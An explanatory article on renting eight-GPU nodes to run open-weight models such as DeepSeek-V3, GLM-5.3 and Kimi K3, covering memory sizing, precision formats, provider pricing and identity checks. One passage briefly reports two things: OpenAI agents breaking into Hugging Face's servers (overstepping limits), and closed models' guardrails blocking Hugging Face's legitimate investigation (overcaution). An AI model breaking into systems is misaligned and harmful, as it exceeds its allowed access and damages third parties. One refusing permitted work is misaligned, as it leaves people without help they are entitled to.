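# Renting eight-GPU servers by the hour to run full-size open AI models: cost, practice and identity checks

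## Open models, eight-GPU nodes and the companies that rent them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download them for free and run the model on a machine of their choice. Running one of the largest open models takes a server with enough graphics processors (GPUs), usually eight, to hold the model in their memory. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy, but people can also rent one by the hour. Narahari (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 GPU Guide 2026*, found on-demand prices between $3.85 and $10.60 per GPU-hour for the H200, a widely rented NVIDIA chip, or about $31 to $85 an hour for eight. Newer chips can cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 per GPU-hour in late November, or about $87 an hour for eight.

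Such rentals raise the questions of how much money and work it takes to turn a bare server into a working model, and who, if anyone, knows the renter's identity. The developer of a closed model can notice misuse and shut the accounts responsible, as Anthropic did recently with users of its Claude models, but the developer of an open model has no accounts to shut. If the user runs an open model on a rented server, the rental company may be the only business that deals with that user.

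### Weights, tokens and experts

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a model's weights as the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that represent what the model knows. Anthropic keeps its weights closed, so customers send requests to servers that run the model and never hold the model itself. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes its weights, and anyone can then run and alter them. (Open-weight is not quite the same as open-source, which refers to published source code. Some models are both.)

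People rent servers to run open models because the models do some jobs well and give users more control. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models at particular jobs, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails of closed ones blocked the reverse engineering as if it were an attack.

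DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful example because its design is well documented and DeepSeek reused it in several later releases, though stronger open models have appeared since. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Training a version of it took 2.788 million GPU-hours, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the cost at roughly $5–6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

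The space a model's parameters take up depends on their number format. Each parameter takes two bytes in a 16-bit format and one byte in 8-bit floating point, or FP8. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8 and published the weights in that format, so the model takes up somewhat less than 700 gigabytes. Other people often compress published weights further, to four bits per parameter or fewer. DeepSeek has also published small models that it trained on the output of R1, a large reasoning model built on V3, using a technique called distillation. People who talk about "running DeepSeek at home" often mean one of these smaller or compressed versions. A full-size model is the complete model at its released precision, meaning the number format in which the developer published it.

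Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A conventional, or dense, model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In this design, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains, the feedforward layers, which hold most of the parameters, consist of separate blocks called experts, and a small trained router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3's router picks 8 of 256 experts, and a shared expert processes every token. About 37 billion parameters, roughly one in eighteen, take part in computing each token.

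DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves a great deal of computation. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), Llama 3.1 405B uses eleven times as many parameters per token, and DeepSeek's base model still did better on most of the benchmarks. However, all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters have to be in memory, so it needs more memory than Llama at the same precision.

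The idle experts can't stay on a disk because the router chooses new experts for every token at every MoE layer, and nobody knows which ones a token will need until it reaches that layer. If the router chose evenly and at random, each token would use 1/32 of the routed experts in a layer. After *n* tokens, the share used at least once would be 1 − (31/32)ⁿ, which is half after 22 tokens and 96% after 100. Real routers choose less evenly, but a paragraph of text can still use much of the model, and a server that handles many users at once needs most of it at nearly every step.

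One could keep some experts in the server's ordinary memory and fetch them when needed, but this is slow. According to the specifications Narahari lists, an H200 reads its own memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, while its connection to the rest of the server carries at most 128 gigabytes per second. Reading 37 billion one-byte parameters takes about 8 milliseconds from one GPU's memory and about 0.3 seconds across that connection. The comparison is rough, since the shared expert and some other parts could stay on the GPU permanently. Hobbyists run large models this way, slowly and usually for one person at a time, but it makes much less sense for someone renting eight fast GPUs by the hour.

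### Why eight GPUs

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold full-size DeepSeek-V3, so the model must be split across several GPUs. The GPUs exchange intermediate results many times for each token, and a slow link between them would leave them waiting for data.

NVIDIA builds the link into a board. According to NVIDIA, the H100 version has eight GPUs and four switch chips. Every GPU connects to all four switches, so any two GPUs can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. That is more than 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe Gen4, the common connection at the time. Server makers add ordinary processors, memory, disks, network cards and power supplies to make a node, which is one server with eight GPUs that can work on a single model together.

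GPUs exchange data more slowly between servers than within one. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes a typical H100 server with eight network cards of 400 gigabits per second each for traffic to other servers. That gives each GPU 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, against 450 on the board. A model that fits inside one node therefore avoids this bottleneck, and its operator doesn't have to coordinate two machines. Rental companies also distinguish between single-node and multi-node products. RunPod, for example, sells "pods", whose GPUs all sit in one node, separately from clusters, which span several nodes.

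NVIDIA has made H100 and H200 boards with four GPUs as well as eight, though the four-GPU boards lack the switches. Four H200s have 564 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for DeepSeek-V3 at its released precision, while the eight-GPU board has 1.1 terabytes, according to NVIDIA. Eight has also become the standard number, and NVIDIA's current HGX boards, which use Blackwell, Blackwell Ultra or Rubin chips, have eight GPUs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out H200s only in groups of eight, as Narahari notes, while RunPod and some others also rent out single GPUs.

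### What a node costs to buy

Narahari puts an eight-GPU H200 server at $320,000 to $420,000, typically about $370,000. He writes for Akash Network, a GPU rental marketplace with some interest in making ownership look expensive. Sellers list lower prices. The manufacturer Supermicro's prices for a server of this type start at €273,766, and Newegg lists the *Supermicro 8U Gold Series GPU Server (SYS-821GE-TNHR-G1)* at $293,354 but has none in stock. Patel and Nishball estimated $270,000 for a server with the older H100 in October 2024. A working figure of $300,000 to $400,000 seems fair for an H200 node, though the lower end depends on whether any seller will actually deliver at that price.

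Buying also brings practical difficulties. Eight H200s can draw 5.6 kilowatts, more than an ordinary household circuit supplies, and the server's processors and fans need additional power. Delivery can also depend on NVIDIA. The German firm Pyramid sells an air-cooled server with eight B300s that takes up ten units of rack height, but according to *Pyramid AI-Server HGX B300 mit acht Blackwell-Ultra-GPUs* (2026), it can ship the machine only after NVIDIA has given its approval.

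Whether buying is cheaper than renting depends almost entirely on how many hours the machine will be used. RunPod charged $4.59 per GPU-hour for H200s in its data centres in August 2026, or about $37 an hour for eight. At that rate, $370,000 would cover roughly 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months of continuous use. A company that serves a model to customers day and night could reach that point, although the costs of electricity, cooling and staff would delay breaking even. A researcher who needs the node ten hours a week would take nineteen years to get there, and the hardware would be obsolete by then.

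### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces

The industry calls this business GPU as a service. A legal explainer on Mondaq distinguishes the contracts by how much the provider manages. In software as a service, the provider runs nearly everything. Renting a node to run one's own copy of a model is infrastructure as a service, in which the provider supplies the computing capacity and the customer has significant control over the applications, data and security.

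Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They rent out GPUs alongside databases, storage and hundreds of other services, mostly to businesses that are already customers. Patel and Nishball argue that this hold on existing customers lets the hyperscalers charge a premium. In *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, Attwood (2025) defines neoclouds as companies that offer GPU rental but not traditional cloud computing. A marketplace connects people who have GPUs, called hosts, with people who want to use them, and takes a cut. It generally owns no GPUs itself.

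Attwood includes Lambda among his case studies of neoclouds, and in 2024 Patel and Nishball counted it among the sector's four giants, with Crusoe, Nebius and CoreWeave. Customers can rent a whole node without a sales negotiation. According to Lambda's *8x NVIDIA B200 instances are now available on-demand! Launch today*, they sign in, choose an eight-GPU instance, a region, storage and firewall rules, and confirm.

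Vast.ai is a marketplace where hosts, ranging from hobbyists with a single gaming PC to professional data centres, set their own prices. A hobbyist's PC is of no use for a full-size model, so renters of eight-GPU nodes will mostly deal with professional data centres. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Vast.ai lets users track data centres by ID number and filter for a more secure tier, but reveals only the underlying provider's country, not its identity.

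RunPod is harder to classify because it has sold two kinds of service. Its Secure Cloud runs in professional data centres and resembles a neocloud, while its Community Cloud is closer to a marketplace, which RunPod describes as a vetted peer-to-peer system connecting individual compute providers to users. According to RunPod's *Community Cloud host program*, the company no longer accepts new hosts, though existing ones may continue and customers can still rent from them. Even in the Secure Cloud, customers don't know whose hardware they are renting. Several RunPod customers told SemiAnalysis that they see only a region and a choice between "secure" and "community", and that getting a good machine feels like playing roulette.

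Companies in one category also rent from companies in another. Microsoft, a hyperscaler with its own data centres, was spending about $200 million a month on GPU capacity from neoclouds in 2024, by Patel and Nishball's estimate. The company that takes a customer's payment, the one that owns the server and the one that runs the building may all be different, and only one of them needs to have the customer's name.

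### What it means to know a customer

The phrase "know your customer" (KYC) comes from banking. Governments require banks to find out who their customers are, mainly to make it harder to launder money, finance terrorism or evade sanctions. In the United States, a bank must generally collect a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number before it opens an account for an individual. It must then check the person's identity, for instance against a passport or a credit bureau's records. When the customer is a company, the bank may also have to find out which people own or control it. After the account is open, the bank must watch for transactions that do not fit what it knows about the customer and report suspicious ones.

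For a cloud provider, KYC would mean establishing who is behind an account before or during the rental, as well as checking that the payment goes through. How much information the provider would have to collect, and from whom, depends on the rule.

The analogy with banking is limited because an IaaS provider sees less of what its customers are doing. A bank carries out its customers' transactions, so it sees the amounts and the recipients. An IaaS provider sees that an account used eight GPUs for six hours and how much data it moved in and out, but does not ordinarily read what the customer typed or what the model wrote. Identity checks could allow the provider to turn away someone on a sanctions list, or to tell investigators afterwards who had rented a particular node, but they would reveal very little about what the renter was doing with it.

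On marketplaces, it is also hard to decide whether the renter is the platform's customer or the host's, a difficulty banks seldom face. The platform holds the account and takes the payment, while the host owns the machine that runs the model. RunPod already requires KYC for hosts in its Community Cloud, which gives it some assurance about who supplies its hardware but no information about who rents it.

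## Which models fit on one rented node

A model fits on a node if its weights, its KV cache and some working memory together take up less space than the node's GPUs have:

weights + KV cache + working memory < GPU memory

The weights usually take up the most GPU memory. Their size is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. The KV cache is GPU memory that stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so it grows with the length of the text and the number of requests the node handles at once. Working memory holds temporary results and the buffers the GPUs use to exchange data.

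At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V3 or R1 take up 671 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, according to Dominguez's *DeepSeek V3 LLM NVIDIA H200 GPU Inference Benchmarking*, so eight of them have 640 GB, too little for the weights alone. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves 457 GB free. The download is slightly larger than 671 GB because it includes an extra module for predicting several tokens at once, but it still fits on eight H200s. *DeepSeek V3/V3.1/R1 Usage*, part of the manual for SGLang, an open-source program that serves models, recommends one node of H200s or two of H100s.

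Newer chips have more memory. The table gives nominal sizes for the common eight-GPU nodes, including those with chips from AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor.

| GPU | Memory per GPU | Memory of eight | Left after DeepSeek-V3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | does not fit |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | 457 GB |
| NVIDIA B200 | 180 GB | 1,440 GB | 769 GB |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | 865 GB |
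| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 2,048 GB | 1,377 GB |
| NVIDIA B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 1,633 GB |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 1,633 GB |

An operator can't fill all of this memory with weights and cache. Serving programs have a setting for the share of GPU memory they may use, and the rest is a safety margin. vLLM is another open-source serving program, and its developers publish a page of instructions for each major model. The *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page sets the share at 95% on H200s, while the *GLM-5.3* page sets it at 80% on AMD chips. At 90%, the program can use 127 GB on each H200. DeepSeek-V3's weights take 84 GB of that, leaving about 43 GB per GPU for the cache.

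### How much memory a conversation takes

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each new token, every layer compares that token with the earlier ones, using two sets of numbers called keys and values. The server keeps the earlier tokens' keys and values in the KV cache, because recomputing them at every step would waste a lot of work.

In a standard design, each layer has many attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel, and each head has its own keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads per layer. If each stored a key and a value of 128 numbers, that would come to 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek instead uses a method called multi-head latent attention. The layer compresses the keys and values of all its heads into 512 numbers, from which it can recover what each head needs, and stores another 64 numbers that carry the token's position. That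 makes 576 numbers per layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes

61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes,

or about 70 KB. A text of 131,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes up roughly 9 GB. With uncompressed keys and values it would take more than 520 GB, and the H200 node would have no room for it. An operator can also store the cache in FP8, which halves it again.

Tensor parallelism is the usual way to spread a model over eight GPUs. It cuts each large matrix of weights into eight pieces, and all eight GPUs work on every token together. In a model with standard attention, this can also divide the cache, because each GPU handles some of the heads and needs only their keys and values. DeepSeek-V3's heads all use the same compressed numbers, so every GPU needs all of those numbers and, according to SGLang, keeps its own copy of the cache. The novel's cache takes up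 9 GB on each GPU, or 74 GB across the node. With 43 GB per GPU available for the cache, the node can hold four such texts at once. It would have room for 37 if it stored each only once.

Data-parallel attention avoids these copies. Each GPU holds all the attention weights but computes attention only for its own requests, so it stores only their cache. The experts stay spread across the eight GPUs, which exchange data before and after each MoE layer. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3* puts the total cache capacity on eight AMD MI350X or MI355X chips at roughly eight times that of tensor parallelism. The gain should be smaller on GPUs with less memory, because each one holds all the attention weights instead of an eighth.

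The method makes room for more requests but not for longer ones, because each request's cache must still fit on one GPU. Later messages in a conversation should go to the GPU that holds the cache for the earlier ones, or the node has to process the earlier text again. vLLM's developers supply a separate program for this routing.

Someone renting a node for their own use can generally ignore this. An 8,000-token request takes 0.56 GB, so 43 GB per GPU is enough for about 76 requests at once, even with a copy of each on every GPU. SGLang's manual advises against data-parallel attention when there are few requests and quick answers matter.

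### What "unquantized" means

Quantizing a model means storing its numbers in fewer bits, which can reduce its quality. People who want an "unquantized" model usually want to avoid that loss. DeepSeek-V3's original weights are in FP8, which uses 8 bits per parameter, although people often assume that an original model uses 16.

People have made 16-bit versions of DeepSeek's models by converting each published FP8 number to BF16, a common 16-bit format. These versions take up 1,342 GB, twice the original size, but contain no more information. SGLang lists both formats as "full precision" but recommends two H200 nodes for BF16 and one for FP8. Its manual also warns against turning on FP8 quantization for DeepSeek-V3, because the weights are already in FP8.

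Precision labels can be misleading even in published tests. Dominguez reports results for DeepSeek-V3 in BF16 on a single H200 node, which can't hold the 1,342 GB of BF16 weights. The command listed for that test loads DeepSeek's own FP8 files, so the weights were probably in FP8, and "BF16" may have described only some of the calculations.

Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, publishes the model in FP8 by default and offers official 16-bit (BF16) weights under a separate name, according to vLLM. The BF16 weights take up about 1.5 TB, while JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*, a third-party conversion, takes up about 756 GB. Someone who asks for GLM-5.3 "unquantized" could reasonably mean the BF16 version. vLLM's instructions call for several nodes to run that version, but by the sizing rule, one node with eight B300s or MI355Xs should also have enough memory.

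Some developers release 4-bit weights themselves. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Moonshot produced them by quantization-aware training, in which the model computes with rounded weights while it is still learning, so training can correct for some of the errors that rounding causes. This began at supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers, and continued through later training. Moonshot used a similar approach for an earlier model and describes the result as "lossless" in *Kimi K2 Thinking*. DeepSeek V4 Pro has its experts in a 4-bit format and most other parameters in FP8. Running Kimi K3 or V4 Pro at full size therefore means running weights that are mostly 4-bit.

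Third-party compression differs because it changes the model after the developer has finished with it. vLLM's *DeepSeek-R1* lists 4-bit versions of R1 from NVIDIA and AMD, and NVIDIA's can run on four B200s. SGLang's manual includes another 4-bit version that runs on eight H100s or eight of NVIDIA's older A100s. The company Inferact has compressed GLM-5.3's weights to about 465 GB.

The makers of these versions choose what to round and how, and their choices may affect the model's behaviour. PhalaCloud's *GLM 5.3 W4AFP8* describes a compressed version that leaves room for about twice as much KV cache as the FP8 weights do. PhalaCloud started from the BF16 weights to avoid rounding numbers that Z.ai had already rounded, and calibrated the compression on records of coding agents at work. The result could hold up better at coding than at other tasks. That trade-off may be worthwhile for ordinary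 use, but a researcher who wants to report how GLM-5.3 itself behaves should run Z.ai's own weights, or at least check that the compressed version gives the same results.

A few developers release a model in both 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* describes an FP8 model for one node of H200s or B200s and mentions a 4-bit version for one node of H100s or A100s. "Released precision" is ambiguous in such cases, so it is clearer to name the format.

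### The leading open models of late 2026

The next table shows the smallest single node in common use that can run each model in its developer's default format. MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Mistral Large 3 now have successors, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4. Developers can change a model's size or format between versions, so a renter should check both before choosing a node for a successor.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Released precision | Size of weights | Smallest single node |
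|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | FP8 | about 671 GB | 8 H200s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6–1.7 trillion | 49 billion | 4-bit experts, most of the rest FP8 | about 893 GB | 8 H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | MXFP4 | about 1,560 GB | 8 B300s or 8 MI355Xs |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 39 billion | FP8 (BF16 also available) | about 756 GB | 8 H200s |
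| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | mostly FP8 | about 1,020 GB (calculated) | 8 H200s |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | FP8 (4-bit also available) | about 675 GB (calculated) | 8 H200s |

None of these models fits on eight H100s in its default format. Eight H200s hold all of them except Kimi K3.

Multiplying the parameter count by the bytes per parameter gives a good size estimate for FP8 models but a less accurate one for 4-bit models. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 TB, according to Lambda, so they don't fit on eight B200s, which have 1,440 GB. At half a byte per parameter, the estimate is 1,400 GB, which would just fit. Part of the difference is that MXFP4 stores a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1,490 GB. The rest is presumably parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher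 precision. For a 4-bit model, it is safer to look up the download size.

Sources also disagree about the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks* gives 1.6 trillion parameters for the April 2026 preview, while DeepSeek's card for the final August version lists 1.7 trillion. NVIDIA (2026), which converted the final version to its own 4-bit format, gives 1.65 trillion. The final version includes a module that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. vLLM's instructions say this module increased the size of the files from about 865 GB to 893 GB, but elsewhere they mention a figure of about 960 GB. Even 960 GB would fit on eight H200s, with 168 GB to spare.

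V4 Pro's architecture helps it fit by reducing the size of the cache. Its context window, the longest text it can take into account, is about a million tokens. At DeepSeek-V3's rate, the cache for that much text would take about 74 GB on one GPU. According to SemiAnalysis, V4 Pro needs only 10% as much cache at a million tokens as DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model in the V3 family. Memory on H200s is still tight, so vLLM limits the context to 800,000 tokens there. The recommended setup uses data-parallel attention, which requires copies of the attention weights and other shared parts that take up memory the cache could otherwise use.

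GLM-5.3 also fits on eight H200s, but vLLM recommends eight B200s for its full context of a million tokens. A rough calculation shows that H200s have slightly too little memory for a text that long. GLM-5.3 has 78 layers and uses the same type of compressed cache as DeepSeek-V3. If it also stores 576 numbers per layer for each token, at one byte each, a text of 1,048,576 tokens needs 47 GB on every GPU under tensor parallelism. The weights take up about 94.5 GB per GPU, which leaves 46.5 GB on an H200 and 85.5 GB on a B200, before working memory. The operator can limit how many requests share that space at once, and vLLM's instructions suggest starting with 32.

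MiMo-V2.5-Pro comes closest to filling the H200 node. Xiaomi gives its size as 1.02 trillion parameters in mixed FP8, so the weights take at least 1,020 GB and leave at most 108 GB free, or under 14 GB per GPU. vLLM's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* nevertheless lists eight H200s as the hardware for the model. Some of its layers use only the last 128 tokens, which keeps their part of the cache small. A renter who expects long texts or many users would be better off with B200s.

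A model that fits in memory may still not run, because the serving software also has to support the chip and the number format. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) lists the AMD MI350X and MI355X for that model but not the MI325X, even though eight MI325Xs could hold it with almost 500 GB to spare under the sizing rule. vLLM's developers do provide instructions for running DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.3 on eight MI300Xs.

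"One server" doesn't always mean eight GPUs, either. NVIDIA's GB200 systems come in trays of four, and V4 Pro needs two trays.

### When one node is not enough

Kimi K3 is the only model in the table that needs a second node on H200s or B200s. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) calls eight B300s or eight MI355Xs the easiest way to run it. Two H200 nodes have 2,256 GB of memory and two B200 nodes have 2,880 GB, so either pair can hold the weights and a fair amount of cache. The BF16 version of DeepSeek-V3 also needs two H200 nodes, though few people have a reason to run it.

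The two nodes need a fast link. vLLM's instructions require InfiniBand, a type of network for high-performance computing, when a model runs across H200 nodes. Lambda, which has run Kimi K3 on two B200 nodes, accepts either InfiniBand or RoCE, which provides a similar service over Ethernet. Both let a network card read and write another machine's memory without the delay of going through that machine's processor and operating system. Two eight-GPU servers from different hosts on a marketplace, connected over the ordinary internet, would not work, so the customer has to rent nodes that the provider has already joined into a cluster.

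How much the nodes communicate depends on how the operator splits the model. vLLM's configuration for H200s uses tensor parallelism across all 16 GPUs. The GPUs typically exchange results twice in each layer, and Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so almost 190 exchanges cross the network for every new token. Lambda uses tensor parallelism only within each node. The first node computes the earlier layers and passes its results to the second, which computes the rest. This arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, needs far fewer exchanges between nodes, but a single request can use only one node at a time. Lambda also limited the context to 49,152 tokens, although Kimi K3 supports a million.

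Adding a second node can make a model much slower. Dominguez ran DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 on one H200 node and on two, with the same requests. At one new request per second, output fell from 773 tokens per second on one node to 272 on two. At eight new requests per second, it fell from 2,864 to 277. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the network, because only the single node used data-parallel attention and the pair ran without an optimisation called CUDA graphs. The software was also an early version that its developers have since improved. Still, a renter who can fit a model on one node has little reason to use two, unless there are more requests than one node can handle.

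When the weights fit but the cache is too large, the operator can limit the length or number of requests, or move part of the cache to the server's ordinary memory, which vLLM supports for V4 Pro. Moving the cache there is more practical than moving experts, because the GPUs can fetch a conversation's cache just once, when the user returns to the conversation.

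## How rental offers are priced and what they include

Each host on a marketplace sets its own prices, so two identical nodes can have very different prices. A neocloud normally publishes one rate for each type of GPU and charges it to everyone who rents without a contract. GPUs were scarce for much of 2026, and providers with low published rates sometimes had nothing left at that price.

### Prices on a marketplace

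A host on Vast.ai sets separate rates for its GPUs, storage and internet traffic, and chooses how long the offer stays open to new renters. It also sets the discount for renters who pay in advance and the lowest bid it will accept for an interruptible rental. Renters can filter offers by GPU, location and the host's reliability.

Filtering for better hosts usually raises the price. According to Spheron's *Vast.ai Pricing 2026* (2026), an unverified host might offer an H100 for $0.90 an hour on a quiet day, while verified data centres charged between $1.50 and $2.27. Spheron competes with Vast.ai, so its comparison deserves some caution, but it makes sense that people pay more for a machine they expect to stay online.

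Hosts can also let customers rent the GPUs in one machine separately. If a customer rents one GPU out of eight, nobody else can use that machine for a model that needs all eight until that customer leaves. A renter who needs a whole node has to search specifically for eight-GPU offers, because the cheapest H100 on the site may well be in a machine with only one GPU free.

On-demand rentals have a fixed price, and other customers can't displace them. According to Vast.ai's guide *GPU Instances*, customers bid for interruptible rentals, and the host runs whichever instances bring in the most money. Suppose a host charges $32 an hour for a node on demand. Anna bids $12, nobody else wants the node, and her model starts. Ben then bids $15, so Anna's instance pauses and his runs. Anna can raise her bid or wait for him to leave. If a third customer pays the full $32, Ben's instance stops too. Vast.ai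 estimates that interruptible rentals save 50–80%.

Customers can convert an on-demand instance to a reserved one by paying in advance, for a discount of up to 50%. This lets them test a machine before committing.

### Prices at neoclouds and hyperscalers

Neoclouds change their on-demand prices only occasionally. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in spring 2026, explains that a provider typically sets a price and keeps it while the share of its GPUs in use rises and falls. The provider cuts the price if too many GPUs sit idle and raises it if nearly all are rented. List prices therefore stay flat for months and then jump.

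Lambda's prices followed this pattern. A node of eight H100s rose from $2.99 per GPU-hour in January 2026 to $3.99 by 20 July, and was still $3.99 in mid-October. Lambda describes access to these machines as "first-come", so when all are taken, a new customer has to wait or go elsewhere. On a marketplace, someone in a hurry can often get a machine by paying more.

Customers who commit for longer can get large discounts. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) puts Microsoft's discount on an eight-H100 machine at about 36% for one year and 56% for three. The customer pays for every hour of the term, so a 36% discount saves money only if they would otherwise have rented the machine for more than 64% of the year. RunPod and Lambda negotiate their long-term prices privately. According to SemiAnalysis, the shortage let providers demand longer contracts and larger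 upfront payments.

Longer rentals can have higher hourly rates, especially when they involve several nodes. Lambda rents clusters of at least 16 GPUs for at least two weeks, and charges $9.86 per GPU-hour for 16 B200s, compared with $6.69 for a single eight-GPU node. The InfiniBand network that joins the nodes presumably explains part of the difference. Running Kimi K3 on two of these nodes would cost about $158 an hour, or $53,000 for the two-week minimum. RunPod charges about $153 an hour for a cluster of 16 B200s, with no minimum term, and $72 an hour for eight B300s, which can hold Kimi K3 on one node.

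### What eight GPUs cost in late 2026

The table shows hourly prices for eight GPUs, before tax. The RunPod and Lambda figures come from the companies' price lists, *GPU Cloud Pricing* and *AI cloud pricing*. Vast.ai has no fixed list. Its site shows live offers and updates them hourly, according to its article *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026), so the Vast.ai row relies on samples other people took. The last row gives, for contrast, the on-demand rates that three comparison articles report for Amazon Web Services (AWS).

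| Provider | Date in 2026 | Eight H100s | Eight H200s | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | 10 October (H100), 4 November (H200) | from about $13 | about $31 (median) | no dated figure |
| RunPod, Secure Cloud | 21 November | $35.12 | $42.32 | $63.92 |
| Lambda | 15 October | $31.92 | not listed | $53.52 |
| AWS, on demand | 10 October (H100), 4 November (H200), September (B200) | $55.04 | about $63 | $113.93 |

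The Vast.ai figures are the least certain because they are per-GPU prices multiplied by eight, and an actual eight-GPU node could cost more or less. IntuitionLabs found a single H100 for about $1.68 an hour from an unverified host. In *NVIDIA H200 Price Comparison (November 2026)*, Peterson (2026), who writes for the rental company Thunder Compute, found a median H200 price of $3.85 per GPU-hour across six verified hosts in the United States and Canada, with offers from $3.63 to $5.54.

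AWS charges about 50% more than RunPod for H200s and roughly twice as much as Lambda for B200s. The other hyperscalers can be more expensive still. IntuitionLabs lists eight H100s on demand at $88.49 an hour at Google and $98.32 at Microsoft. Google is much cheaper for customers who can be flexible about when they start. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists the same eight-H100 machine at $38.32 an hour.

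RunPod's Community Cloud is also cheaper than its Secure Cloud. It rents H100s of the type in the table from $2.69 per GPU-hour and H200s from $3.59, so a node of eight H200s would start at about $29 an hour if one of the remaining hosts had a full node free.

Renters should also check which version of a chip they are getting. The eight-GPU boards use modules that NVIDIA calls SXM, but NVIDIA also sells the H100 and H200 as plug-in cards called PCIe and NVL. RunPod charges $2.89 an hour for an H100 PCIe and $4.39 for an H100 SXM. The cards lack the switches that connect all eight GPUs on a board. Peterson notes that bridges can connect H200 NVL cards only in groups of two or four. A server with eight of the cheaper cards may therefore have enough memory for a model but run it slowly.

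### Whether a whole node was available

A per-GPU price doesn't show whether eight GPUs were free in one machine, so the RunPod and Vast.ai figures show what a node would cost but not whether anyone could have rented one that day. RunPod prices its pods by the GPU, and its price list doesn't include stock. Peterson doesn't report how many GPUs the six Vast.ai hosts had in each machine. Lambda's rates are for eight-GPU machines, but its price list doesn't include stock either. Beam's *NVIDIA B200 Pricing*, which dates from shortly before 1 October, cites a price tracker that listed Lambda's eight-B200 node as out of stock.

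AWS sells these GPUs in eight-GPU machines, but customers may struggle to get one at the on-demand price. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said that people could rarely start such a machine on demand and had to use Capacity Blocks, which are advance reservations. Customers book them up to eight weeks ahead, for one day to several weeks, and pay upfront, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. At the October rate of $47.76 an hour that IntuitionLabs found, eight H100s cost about $1,146 a day. Eight B300s cost $112.32 an hour under the same scheme, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

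One Reddit comment is weak evidence, but SemiAnalysis staff had similar trouble finding GPUs for clients in early 2026. On-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. When they looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had none at all, and some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single nodes.

A marketplace can also list machines that customers can't book. *GPU.net*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reviews the marketplace of that name, which advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers and charged $2.15 an hour for an H100. All the H100 and H200 SXM machines appeared unavailable and returned a booking error when the reviewers tried to rent them. They eventually got one H100 PCIe.

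Someone planning to use a node on a particular day should check stock beforehand and have an alternative. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.3, for example, fit on either H200s or B200s, so a renter can take whichever is available.

### The 2026 price rise

Rental prices fell in 2025. That June, AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced cuts of up to 45% for its H100 machines. SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026.

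In January 2026, AWS raised the Capacity Block price of one of its eight-H200 machines from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions. In July it raised the rate again, to $5.97 per GPU, according to the Miami Herald. That is about $48 an hour for all eight, 38% more than before the January increase.

Short-term rental prices rose much faster. In October, Asianet Newsable reported figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had taken from Ornn Data, a company that tracks GPU prices. Since January, rental prices had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, although hardware normally gets cheaper with age.

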